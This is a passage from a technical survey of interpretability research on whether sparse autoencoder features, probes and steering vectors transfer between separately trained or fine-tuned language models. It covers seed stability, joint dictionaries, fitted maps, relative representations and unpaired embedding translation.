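The Mamba comparison scores 0.681, which is 0.319 short of a perfect correlation. Changing only the SAEs accounts for 0.194 of this gap, retraining Pythia adds 0.081, and changing the architecture adds another 0.044. If 0.196 is treated as 0% and 0.806, the score when only the SAEs change, as 100%, the Mamba comparison reaches about 80% and the retrained Pythia about 87%. These rescaled scores suggest that the models share most of what this type of SAE can reliably find, a stronger conclusion than the raw score would support.

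The baseline has to use the same kind of SAE as the main comparison. When Lan and colleagues trained two TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m from different seeds, the average SVCCA for matching layers was only 0.376, well below the 0.70 between two Gemma models. But they had trained the Pythia SAEs on only 100 million tokens, which they consider too few to capture the features well. For two ReLU SAEs on a tiny one-layer model, the score reached 0.94 after filtering. We can't infer from either result how high the Gemma score could have been.

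Starting SAEs from the same random weights can also make a baseline look too good. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, began with the same seed. They think this probably explains why other researchers could match features so well between adjacent layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, another type of SAE, to shared initialisation. These cases make it more plausible that McCann's decoders also matched closely because they shared a starting point.

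### Unstable features in stable subspaces

Two SAEs can learn different individual features that still span the same subspace. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated this by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each from a different seed. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

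About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. These numbers are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but the studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match. They also tested other types of SAE, each with 16,384 features:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | EV | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
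| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAE was by far the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. More training reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK SAE, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

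Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

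The individual directions changed from seed to seed, but the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They created 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane, then trained SAEs on sums of eight features at a time. The SAEs recovered the 80 features almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared in another SAE about a quarter of the time. Any point in a plane can be described with two coordinates, so many different sets of directions can account for the same data. The six and five face units that Li and colleagues imagined would differ for the same reason.

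The subspace in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. The unstable features' effective number of dimensions was 59% to 65% of the layer's width, or roughly 450 to 500 of its 768 dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical direction's squared length, so some overlap between seeds is inevitable. The close agreement on the main directions is therefore better evidence than the overlap of the whole subspaces. The researchers also say their model shows one way instability can arise and doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

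In a repeat of the experiment on a GPT-2 model with random weights, the share of features that were stable across SAE seeds fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of the features still scored well, so a convincing description is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned. Stability across seeds separates the trained model from the untrained one much better than description scores do.

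### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can avoid matching two finished dictionaries by training one dictionary on several models at once. One way is to use a crosscoder, the variant of the SAE that can also follow features through training. As *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) describes it, a crosscoder for two models with activations a₁ and a₂ computes a single code,

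f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + b),

and reconstructs each model's activations from f with a separate decoder. Every feature therefore has one direction in each model, and these directions don't have to agree.

A crosscoder can't test whether a feature fires at the same time in both models, because it uses a single value in f for both. It can show that a feature belongs to only one model, if the feature's direction in the other model is near zero in length. But it can also merge two different features. Suppose one model has a feature for doctors and the other has a feature for hospitals. Doctors and hospitals often occur in the same texts, and the training objective favours one active entry over two, so the crosscoder might learn one "shared" feature that neither model has.

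Other joint dictionaries have similar risks. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE to reconstruct the activations of several models from those of any one of them. *SPARC* (2025) gives each model its own encoder but forces all the models to use the same set of active features for each input. The paper acknowledges that this rule "structurally enforces shared activation patterns".

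*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The researchers trained one dictionary on four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers aligned stretches of tokens that covered the same text. In half of the training steps, they used all four models together to select the active features. In the other half, they used one model picked at random to select the features for all four, so each encoder also learned to work alone. The table shows the median correlation between the activations of matching features.

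| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs on different models, matched afterwards | 0.45 |
| Separate SAEs on one model, different seeds | 0.77 |
| SharedSAE, each model choosing alone | 0.79 |
| SharedSAE, all models choosing together | 0.90 |

The correlation was 0.90 when the models chose together and 0.79 when each chose alone, so some of the apparent agreement comes from the selection rule. The effect was larger for SPARC, whose correlation was higher than SharedSAE's when the models chose together but lower when each chose alone. SPARC's EV on Gemma 3 also fell from 0.63 to 0.25.

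The remaining 0.79 is slightly above the figure for two SAEs trained separately on one model. Separate SAEs can divide the same activations in different ways, whereas joint training makes the encoders share one division. Joint training also rewards each encoder for producing codes that can be used to reconstruct the other models' activations, which resembles training thousands of probes to find the same properties in every model. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that four different models are more alike than one model is to itself.

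That makes the agreement partly a product of training, but it is still informative. When an encoder runs on new text, it receives only its own model's activations, so it can't detect a property they don't contain. The high correlations therefore show that all four models contain much of the same information in a form a simple encoder can read. They don't show that each model would divide the information into these features without the others. Including a transformer with random weights among the four would help show how many of the shared features simply describe the text.

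Ognev and colleagues also froze the dictionary and trained an encoder and decoder for a model that was not used to create it. They did this with each of the four models in turn, and the average EV was 98% of that achieved by an SAE trained for that model alone. The existing features therefore work well for new models, although the new encoder still learns to select the same features as the earlier encoders.

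Descriptions of the features also transferred, but the features' roles agreed less. Ognev and colleagues scored each feature by its effect on the output, and the scores correlated at only 0.48 between models. They therefore claim only partial agreement in function.

A feature can also recur without having a detectable role in the behaviour under study. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo trained crosscoders on a language model and a version of it fine-tuned on mathematics. The features that seemed specific to the fine-tuned version reappeared across seeds. But in a test with a sample of 100, the effect of removing them was not detectably more specific to the task than the effect of a random change of the same size.

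## How well do features transfer through a fitted map?

With a fitted map, a probe from one language model usually works in another almost as well as a probe trained on that model. Steering vectors keep less of their effect, and sparse autoencoders need further training. Fitting the map takes only unlabelled text that both models can process. The losses come partly from real differences between the models and partly from errors in the map, and few experiments separate the two.

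### Different rules for reading and writing

Let A be the model that supplies a part and B the model that receives it. With activations written as rows, researchers fit an affine map in each direction:

h_B ≈ h_A P_up + b_up

h_A ≈ h_B P_down + b_down

A vector v that writes to the activations, such as a steering vector or a row of an SAE's decoder, becomes vP_up in B. A vector w that reads from the activations, such as a probe or a column of an SAE's encoder, becomes P_down w, where P_down is used in place of the inverse of P_up.

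A researcher can use the wrong rule without noticing. In run A of the four-input example, the vector (0, 1) both writes and reads feature two. In run C, the vector that writes it becomes (−3, 0) and the vector that reads it becomes (−1/3, 0). Using the wrong rule here would change only the vector's length, and rescaling every vector to length 1 would hide the mistake. For a vector that mixes both features, such as (1, 1), the wrong rule would also give the wrong direction. The two rules agree for every vector only if the map is a rotation.

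*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which steers larger models with vectors from smaller ones, departs from these rules by adding the map's shift, b_up, to the mapped vector. Under that formula, a steering vector of length zero would still push the larger model along b_up.

Maps fitted in opposite directions between two real models are not exact inverses of each other. Suppose a coordinate has variance 1 in both models and the two versions correlate at 0.8. Least squares then multiplies by 0.8 in each direction, so a round trip returns only 0.64 of the original value. Coordinates on which the models agree less shrink more, so the transferred vector also turns away from its proper direction, which rescaling the whole vector cannot correct.

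### Moving a dictionary into a larger model

Chen and colleagues moved whole SAEs between the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models that they had stitched together. In row notation, an SAE computes f = σ(hW_e + b_e) and ĥ = fW_d + b_d. To use A's SAE on B, they map B's activations down to A, apply the SAE and map the reconstruction back up. Everything except σ is affine, so the three steps collapse into a single SAE on B with

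W_e′ = P_down W_e, b_e′ = b_down W_e + b_e,

W_d′ = W_d P_up, b_d′ = b_d P_up + b_up.

The table shows how well the SAEs worked before any further training. Unexplained variance is 1 − EV. The other columns show how much the model's loss rises when a reconstruction replaces its activations. For the last column, the researchers mapped the larger model's activations down and back up without an SAE.

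| Models | Unexplained variance, smaller model | Unexplained variance, larger model | Rise in loss, smaller model | Rise in loss, larger model | Rise in loss, round trip only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The transferred SAEs do better than random ones but are not usable as they are. In the larger Pythia model, the loss rises by 2.16, which means the correct next token typically gets about a ninth of its former probability.

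Chen and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on rank. The residual stream has width 512 in Pythia-70M and 768 in Pythia-160M. Every transferred encoder column has the form P_down w, so they all lie in a subspace of at most 512 dimensions, and the same is true of the decoder rows. If the larger model represents something only in the remaining 256 dimensions, no transferred feature can detect it or write it, however many features the dictionary has.

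The round trip measures the degradation caused by this limit, because it passes the larger model's activations through the smaller width without an SAE. For Gemma, adding that degradation to what the SAE causes on its own model gives 0.80, close to the observed 0.85. The same sum is 0.51 for Pythia and 0.12 for GPT-2, far below the observed figures, so the rank limit can't be the main problem in those models. More likely, the map turns reconstruction errors that barely affect the smaller model into errors that greatly affect the larger one.

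A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, an SAE that started from the transferred weights reached an EV of around 0.9 with 30% to 50% less computation than one that started from random weights. This comparison counts the computation for fitting the map, which is about 1% of what training an SAE takes. It doesn't count training the smaller model's SAE, which took 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than the 6 × 10¹⁶ in half of a full SAE training run on the larger model. The method therefore saves computation only if the smaller model's SAE already exists or is worth having anyway.

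### Which features survive the move

Chen and colleagues also asked which kinds of feature transfer best. They had a language model rewrite sentences to change the meaning but keep the grammar and punctuation. They classified a feature as structural if it fired on every version of a sentence, and as semantic otherwise. They then compared each feature's contribution to predicting the next token before and after the transfer.

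Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. The researchers suggest that a larger model may use its extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings and represent the core structure of language much as a smaller model does. But they point out that structural features fire more often, so losing them would add more error to a least-squares fit. Comparing structural and semantic features that fire equally often would show how much of the difference comes from frequency.

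A probe trained on the smaller Pythia model's full activations was about as accurate on the larger model's activations, once these were mapped into the smaller model's space, as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Without retraining, probes that used only a few SAE features usually beat random features but did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining them on the same transferred features made them almost as accurate as probes that used the larger model's own SAE. The transferred features therefore still contained the information, and the poor accuracy came from the probes' old weights.

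### Steering into German, but not Latvian

For steering, Chen and colleagues used vectors that make Gemma 2 answer English prompts in another language. Each vector is the difference between the mean activations for the target language and English. The table gives the share of 163 responses that were in the target language.

| Target language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
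|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Hungarian | 2% | 1% | 72% | 6% |
| Latvian | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The researchers fitted the map on web text, and transfer worked better for languages that are common in such text. In French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the vectors from the smaller model worked far better than the larger model's own. Something evidently went wrong with the larger model's vectors in these languages, so they are a poor standard for judging the transferred ones.

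The researchers summarise the results by dividing each transferred vector's success rate by that of the model's own vector and capping the ratio at 1. They report that the ratios cluster near 0 and 1, but some of these ratios mean little. Latvian on the 9B model counts as a complete failure, although the model's own vector didn't work either. Romanian counts as a perfect transfer because the success rate rose from 0% to 1%.

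The experiment also needed target-language text from the receiving model. The steering method sets the activation's component along the vector to its average value for the target language, and the researchers recomputed this average after each transfer. Anyone with that text could compute the receiving model's own vector directly, so the results are stronger evidence that the models share structure than that transferring vectors saves effort.

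### Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Models from one family share their tokenizer and much of their training data, so transfer between families is a harder test. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps with ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) on 12,800 neutral texts, none of which were used to define the concepts.

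A probe's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the margin above 0.5 that the target model's own probes achieved. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors when both disturbed neutral text by the same amount. In 11 of the 12 cases, the probe kept a larger share than the steering vector.

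The comparison overstates how well the probes transfer, because AUROC near its maximum hardly changes with the separation between the two classes. A probe that loses a third of that separation still keeps about 85% of the amount by which its AUROC exceeded 0.5. Measured by separation, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79%, which was still more than the steering vectors kept in 9 of the 12 cases.

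Sadeghi and Becker also tried each rule on the wrong kind of vector. The table gives the transferred vector's performance as a share of the target's own.

| Transfer | Correct rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probes between Llama and Qwen | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.62 to 0.86 |
| Steering vectors between Llama and Qwen | 0.54 to 0.93 | 0.39 to 0.85 |
| Probes into Gemma | 0.86 to 0.91 | −0.10 to 0.17 |
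| Steering vectors from Gemma | 0.62 to 0.81 | −0.13 to 0.07 |

Choosing the wrong rule matters most when one of the models is Gemma. In Gemma, the usual steering vector (the difference between the two class means) is a poor probe, with an AUROC of about 0.6, while the best probes reach 0.96 or more. Most of the vector's length therefore lies along directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept.

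A Procrustes rotation transferred probes about as well as the affine map in 10 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker didn't steer with the rotation, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* does use one for steering. It fits the rotation on one set of concepts, steers with others, and includes a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs as a control.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits its map without running either model, using the output weight vectors that the two models assign to the same tokens. It transfers steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version, and between sizes of GPT-2. The transferred vectors mostly showed the same trends as the originals. Strictly, such a map applies to vectors used to measure activations, because a model scores each token by the dot product of its final activation with that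 token's output vector. Steering vectors are added to activations, so using the map on them relies on the two spaces being close to rotations of each other.

### Moving a weight update

The same rules suggest how to move a small fine-tuning update between models. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with less compute, freezes a model's weights and adds a low-rank matrix to some of them. In the simplest case, the update has rank one and acts on the residual stream, so it changes h to h + (ha)c, where the column vector a reads from the stream and the row vector c writes to it. In the other model, a should become P_down a and c should become cP_up.

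Chen and colleagues propose moving LoRA updates through their maps but leave it to future work. Most updates would be harder to move than the one above. For example, an update to the first matrix of an MLP block reads from the residual stream but writes to the block's hidden neurons, which have their own axes. A map between residual streams doesn't cover those axes, so researchers would need another map for each block. Few neurons match between separately trained GPT-2 models, which suggests that relabelling the neurons wouldn't be enough.

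A task vector, the full difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, has this problem in every layer. Even with perfect maps, the update might not work, because it was trained to cooperate with one model's other weights. (Models fine-tuned from a common ancestor avoid much of the difficulty.)

### Is a rotation enough?

In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023), Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues compared several maps between pretrained encoders with different architectures. They ran both encoders on the same examples, about as many as there are dimensions, and fitted each map to the resulting pairs of representations. They then gave the translated representations to a linear classifier trained on the target encoder. The table shows average accuracy.

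| Task | Classifier on its own encoder | No map | Least-squares linear map | Rotation | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 96% | 15% | 89% | 91% | 94% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76% | 7% | 62% | 71% | 68% |
| TREC question types | 87% | 20% | 74% | 79% | 82% |
| DBpedia topics | 78% | 7% | 62% | 66% | 66% |

The rotation did better than the least-squares map on all four tasks. The least-squares map is more flexible, so it can fit noise when there is only about one example per dimension. The affine map is even more flexible but did well, probably because the researchers fitted it by gradient descent, which can stop before it fits the noise.

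Maiorca and colleagues first scaled every coordinate to the same variance, so calling their whole map a rotation is slightly inaccurate. In the four-input example, this scaling would make run C an exact rotation of run A. When they instead scaled each vector to length 1, the rotation's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 71% to 68%, so most of its success doesn't depend on stretching the axes.

Linear maps also work well for networks that generate images. In *Comparing the latent space of generative models* (2022), Asperti and Tonelli fitted them between the latent codes of face generators, using as few as 150 images. Mapping between two trainings of the same generator produced faces almost identical to the originals. Mapping between different kinds of generator mostly preserved the pose, colours and background, but could change finer details.

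Some researchers have tried nonlinear maps. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, used an invertible network to translate between copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, that differed only in their random seeds. Each layer of the translator leaves some coordinates, x₁, unchanged and uses them to rescale and shift the rest, x₂, which become x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁). Because x₁ is unchanged, the layer can be reversed exactly, however complicated s and t are.

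They fine-tuned the models on three classification tasks, replaced one model's last-layer activations with activations translated from another model, and kept the original classifier. The table gives the distance between the translated and true activations, followed by the classifier's accuracy.

| Map | MNLI (inference) | SST-2 (sentiment) | MRPC (paraphrase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.102, 37% | 0.090, 54% | 0.064, 46% |
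| Invertible network | 0.046, 76% | 0.052, 74% | 0.031, 86% |
| Unrestricted network | 0.037, 30% | 0.045, 64% | 0.026, 54% |
| Random labels | 34% | 50% | 53% |

The unrestricted network came closest to the true activations on every task, but its accuracy was near chance on two of them. Ren and colleagues suggest that it distorts features the classifier needs. The distance averaged over all directions can be small despite this distortion, because a classifier with two or three classes depends on very few directions.

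This is weak evidence that BERT seeds need a nonlinear map. The accuracy of linear regression varied widely between pairs of models, with a standard deviation of 24 to 31 percentage points. The researchers also fitted their maps on samples of only 1,600 texts, about two for each of BERT's 768 dimensions, so an unpenalised linear fit was likely to overfit.

### Translating without pairs

All of these maps need pairs of activations for the same inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that doesn't need such pairs. It works on text embeddings, the single vectors that search engines use to represent whole passages, and learns from two collections of them, made by different models from different texts.

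Vec2vec translates embeddings between two models through a shared space, and it trains for several goals at once. A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. The translator is also trained to recover the original vector after a translation there and back, and to preserve the dot products between embeddings. In a test on one pair of models, removing any of the main components reduced the results to roughly chance.

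Jha and colleagues scored each translation by finding the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings in the target space. On text like the training data, the nearest one was correct 82% to 100% of the time. In six of the 20 pairings, both models started from BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. The other 14 had a success rate near zero without translation, so their results are stronger evidence that the translation works.

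Performance fell sharply on medical records, with success rates from 1% to 60% across the 14 pairings. Cosine similarity, which Jha and colleagues emphasise, stayed high, but it is a weak measure because embeddings from one model tend to share a large common component, which raises the cosine between any two of them. Translations from the Granite model to the GTE model had an average cosine of 0.85 with the correct embedding, yet picked it out only 8% of the time. Translation to and from CLIP was also unreliable, with success rates from 0% to 72%.

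*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) used a nearly orthogonal linear map and got equal or better results on almost every pairing. The method groups each collection into about 20 clusters, then matches clusters between collections by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others in its own collection. It uses the matched clusters to find approximate pairs of texts and fits a first Procrustes rotation to those pairs. It then repeatedly rotates the embeddings, finds their nearest neighbours in the other space and refits.

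Dar's method found the right embedding at least 96% of the time for all 20 pairings. It used 60,000 texts and took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor and sometimes fails to train. Dar's method also failed on rare occasions, but even then it found the right embedding about 90% of the time. Vec2vec's nonlinear network therefore seems unnecessary for these models, at least on text like the training data, the only kind Dar tested.

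If the points in the four-input example are unlabeled, they can't be paired across runs. Each run is then just a set of four points, two of them 4 apart and two of them 2 apart. Matching the shapes shows which axis in run A corresponds to which in run B, but not whether to reverse the sign of either feature. Real collections are less symmetrical, so their finer details can determine the signs as well. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* similarly says that means and covariances alone can't identify the rotation, but finer geometry can.

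Run C causes a worse problem because its most widely separated pair represents feature two, whereas run A's represents feature one. Matching the shapes would therefore pair the wrong features with high confidence. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) shows that, in general, alignment without paired data is well defined only if the distances between data points are the same in both representations.

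Text-embedding models are good candidates for meeting this condition because they are built to place similar texts close together. The residual streams of language models are not built for this, so these results don't show that unpaired alignment would work on them. Researchers who can run both models seldom need unpaired alignment, since they can produce as many pairs as they like. Someone with only a stolen database of embeddings can't produce pairs, which is why Jha and colleagues treat the method as a security risk. For some pairs of models, they extracted information from as many as 80% of a sample of 50 company emails, using only the translated embeddings.

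### What remains after alignment

A fitted map returns a vector even for a feature that the other model lacks. Suppose model A distinguishes Latvian from Lithuanian, while model B has a single direction for both. The map will send A's Latvian vector to roughly that direction, and B may then answer in either language. The transferred vector alone doesn't reveal this mismatch, but researchers can check for it by measuring how well the mapped activations predict the original feature's strength on new text that contains both languages.

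A linear map can make errors even when both models have the feature, if they store it in nonlinearly related ways. Suppose model A stores a quantity x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and model B stores x³. The best linear map multiplies by 0.6, so it turns a step of 0.1 in A into a step of 0.06 in B. The correct step is 0.001 if x starts at 0 and about 0.27 if x starts at 0.9. A probe would be less affected, because x³ keeps the inputs in the same order as x. This may be one reason why probes transfer better than steering vectors.

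Rare features are hard to transfer because the fitting data contain few examples of them. A few examples would be enough if the relation between the models were exactly linear and noise-free, but the fit favours common, high-variance directions, and a ridge penalty strengthens this bias. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. They acknowledge that some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than the models.

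Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with vectors for following formatting instructions, which transferred much less well than the language vectors. They had computed these vectors at the end of chat prompts, where special formatting tokens appear, and the data used to fit their map contained no such tokens. The obvious remedy is to add suitable text to the fitting data, but a transfer saves less work the more that data must resemble the concept's own examples.

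A feature that transfers accurately can still have a different effect in the new model, because the later layers differ. In GPT-2 small, one feature makes a later attention head less active. When Chen and colleagues transferred it to GPT-2 medium, it made one head less active and another more active. Conversely, a transferred vector can be poorly aligned with the new model's own vector and still have much of the same effect. When Sadeghi and Becker moved sentiment vectors into Gemma, the vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own sentiment vector, but about 70% of its effect.

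Even a perfect map can't turn a vector that steers poorly in its original model into a good steering vector in another. Within each of Sadeghi and Becker's three models, the best probe for truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference between class means, when both disturbed neutral text by the same amount.

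## Can coordinates be made to agree without fitting a map for each pair?

Networks can have the same coordinates without a fitted map if they share something that fixes those coordinates, such as reference inputs, starting weights or layers that stay frozen during training. Only reference inputs can help once two networks have been trained separately, and they suit probes better than steering vectors. Shared starting weights matter most in practice, because most language models in use are fine-tuned versions of another model.

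### Describing inputs by comparison

Moschella and colleagues choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by how similar it is to each of them. If e(x) is a network's activation vector for input x, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, the relative representation of x is the list

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₖ))).

Each network computes this list from its own activations. The third number is the similarity to the third anchor, so it has the same meaning in every network. The list has k entries however wide the layer is.

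The cosine of two vectors u and v is u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖). Applying the same rotation to both vectors leaves their dot product and lengths unchanged, so the cosine stays the same. Multiplying every activation by c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c², so rescaling doesn't change the cosine either. Shifting the activations can change it, so the method relies on normalisation to keep them centred.

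Stretching some directions more than others doesn't cancel either. In the four-input example, let inputs 1 and 3 be the anchors. The original four inputs get the same lists in all three runs, because each lies along a single axis and the stretch in run C doesn't turn it. The difference appears with a fifth input that has both features:

| Run | Activations for input 5 | Cosine with input 1 | Cosine with input 3 |
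|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| B | (−1, 2) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| C | (−3, 2) | 0.55 | 0.83 |

Suppose we train a detector on run A's lists to recognise inputs that resemble input 1 more than input 3. It works on run B without any change, but gives the wrong answer for input 5 on run C.

Relative representations also lose information. Cosines don't depend on length, so (2, 1) and (4, 2) get the same list. More is lost if the anchors don't cover the space. If inputs 1 and 2 were the anchors, inputs 3 and 4 would both get (0, 0), although they are opposites.

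### Stitching with no map

A decoder or classifier trained on relative representations can accept another network's relative representations without further training. Moschella and colleagues call this zero-shot stitching. The table compares it with stitching in ordinary coordinates. In the image tasks, the encoders differ only in their random seeds, and the scores measure error. In the text tasks, the encoders are different pretrained transformers, and the scores are F1, which combines precision and recall.

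| Task | Ordinary, own encoder | Ordinary, other encoder | Relative, own encoder | Relative, other encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST reconstruction error | 0.66 | 97.79 | 1.18 | 2.83 |
| CIFAR-100 reconstruction error | 2.13 | 97.17 | 3.50 | 18.03 |
| TREC question types | 92% | 21% | 88% | 76% |
| DBpedia topics | 99% | 7% | 97% | 80% |

On average, relative representations remove most of the damage from changing encoders, but they give somewhat worse results with the original encoder. Results vary widely between pairs of encoders, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points on DBpedia. Results on ImageNet were weaker. A classifier trained with one vision transformer scored 79% with that encoder, 48% with a smaller transformer and 31% with a convolutional network.

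The anchors can come from outside the task. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier to judge English product reviews, then gave it Spanish reviews encoded by a Spanish language model. It scored 44% in ordinary coordinates and 83% with translated reviews as anchors. With matching Wikipedia sentences as anchors, it scored 79%.

This approach can't reuse a probe that reads ordinary activations, because the probe must be trained on lists of cosines from the start. An affine map of the kind Chen and colleagues fitted leaves the existing probe usable. Relative representations do avoid the need for a separate fit for each pair: ten models form 45 pairs, but each model only has to process the anchors once. (Fitting maps from nine of the models to the tenth would also avoid most of the 45 fits.)

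Steering is harder because we can't add a list of cosines to a network's activations. Maiorca's thesis brings together fourteen related methods, including one that converts relative representations back into another network's ordinary coordinates. Maiorca argues that all these methods depend on correspondence, meaning knowledge of which inputs or concepts match across networks. Anchors supply that knowledge, so we don't have to fit a map for each pair, but we still need shared examples.

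### When angles differ

In *From Bricks to Bridges*, Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023) tested whether retraining preserves angles, as the original method assumes. They replaced the cosine with Euclidean (straight-line) distance, Manhattan distance (the sum of the differences in each coordinate) and Chebyshev distance (the largest single difference). The measure that agreed best across seeds varied with the architecture and dataset, and they concluded that no single choice works everywhere.

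They therefore compute all four lists and train a small network to combine them. On a task with linked scientific papers, stitching accuracy was 53% with cosines alone and 77% with the combination. On TREC, with the ALBERT language model as encoder, accuracy was 54% with cosines alone and 65% with either Manhattan distance alone or the combination.

Manhattan distance does surprisingly well for a measure that changes under rotation, possibly because the layers are wide. When the difference between two vectors is spread over hundreds of units, its Manhattan length is roughly proportional to its Euclidean length, so a rotation barely changes it. Chebyshev distance depends only on the unit where the two vectors differ most, and it usually gave the lowest accuracy.

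Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, measure the distance from an input's code to an anchor's code by how much the decoder's output changes along the straight line between them. They decode points at small steps along the line and add up the differences between successive outputs. For autoencoders, the outputs are images, and a pixel means the same thing in every network, so these distances can be compared across networks.

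This can cancel the stretch in run C. If the decoders of A and C turn corresponding codes into the same images, the path from input 5 to an anchor passes through the same images in both runs, so it has the same length. The argument holds for any affine map, because affine maps keep straight lines straight, but only approximately for a nonlinear map.

These distances matched images across autoencoders trained from different seeds more accurately than cosines did, and the results depended less on the choice of anchors. Five anchors were enough to stitch two autoencoders together, but Yu and colleagues used them to estimate a transformation between the codes, which is again a map for one pair. The method also takes more computation, since describing one input with eight steps and 300 anchors requires about 2,400 passes through the decoder. Classifiers have no image decoder, so the researchers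 first had to train an extra output layer for them.

### Why fine-tuned models keep their parent's axes

A fine-tuned model starts in its parent's coordinates, and little in training pushes it away from them. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change the loss if the next weights undo the rotation, so a step of gradient descent has no component in that direction. Adam's steps can have such a component, but fine-tuning usually changes the weights much less than the original training did.

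Moving SAEs between a model and its chat version shows how much of the coordinate system stays the same after fine-tuning. The table gives results for a middle layer of Mistral-7B on web text. The last column is how much the model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations.

| SAE trained on | Applied to | EV | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 0.68 | 0.12 |
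| Base model | Chat model | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Chat model | Chat model | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Chat model | Base model | 0.53 | 0.28 |

The base model's SAE works almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE, whereas McCann's unchanged SAEs often had a negative EV on separately trained models. These figures leave out the fewer than 1% of activations with extreme lengths, mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. Including them lowers the base SAE's EV on the chat model to 0.32. Training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens raises this to 0.65, while training a new SAE uses 800 million.

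Learned features may not transfer between two models even when one was fine-tuned from the other. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) failed to transfer between the base and chat versions of the first Gemma 2B model, whose weights differ more than is usual after fine-tuning.

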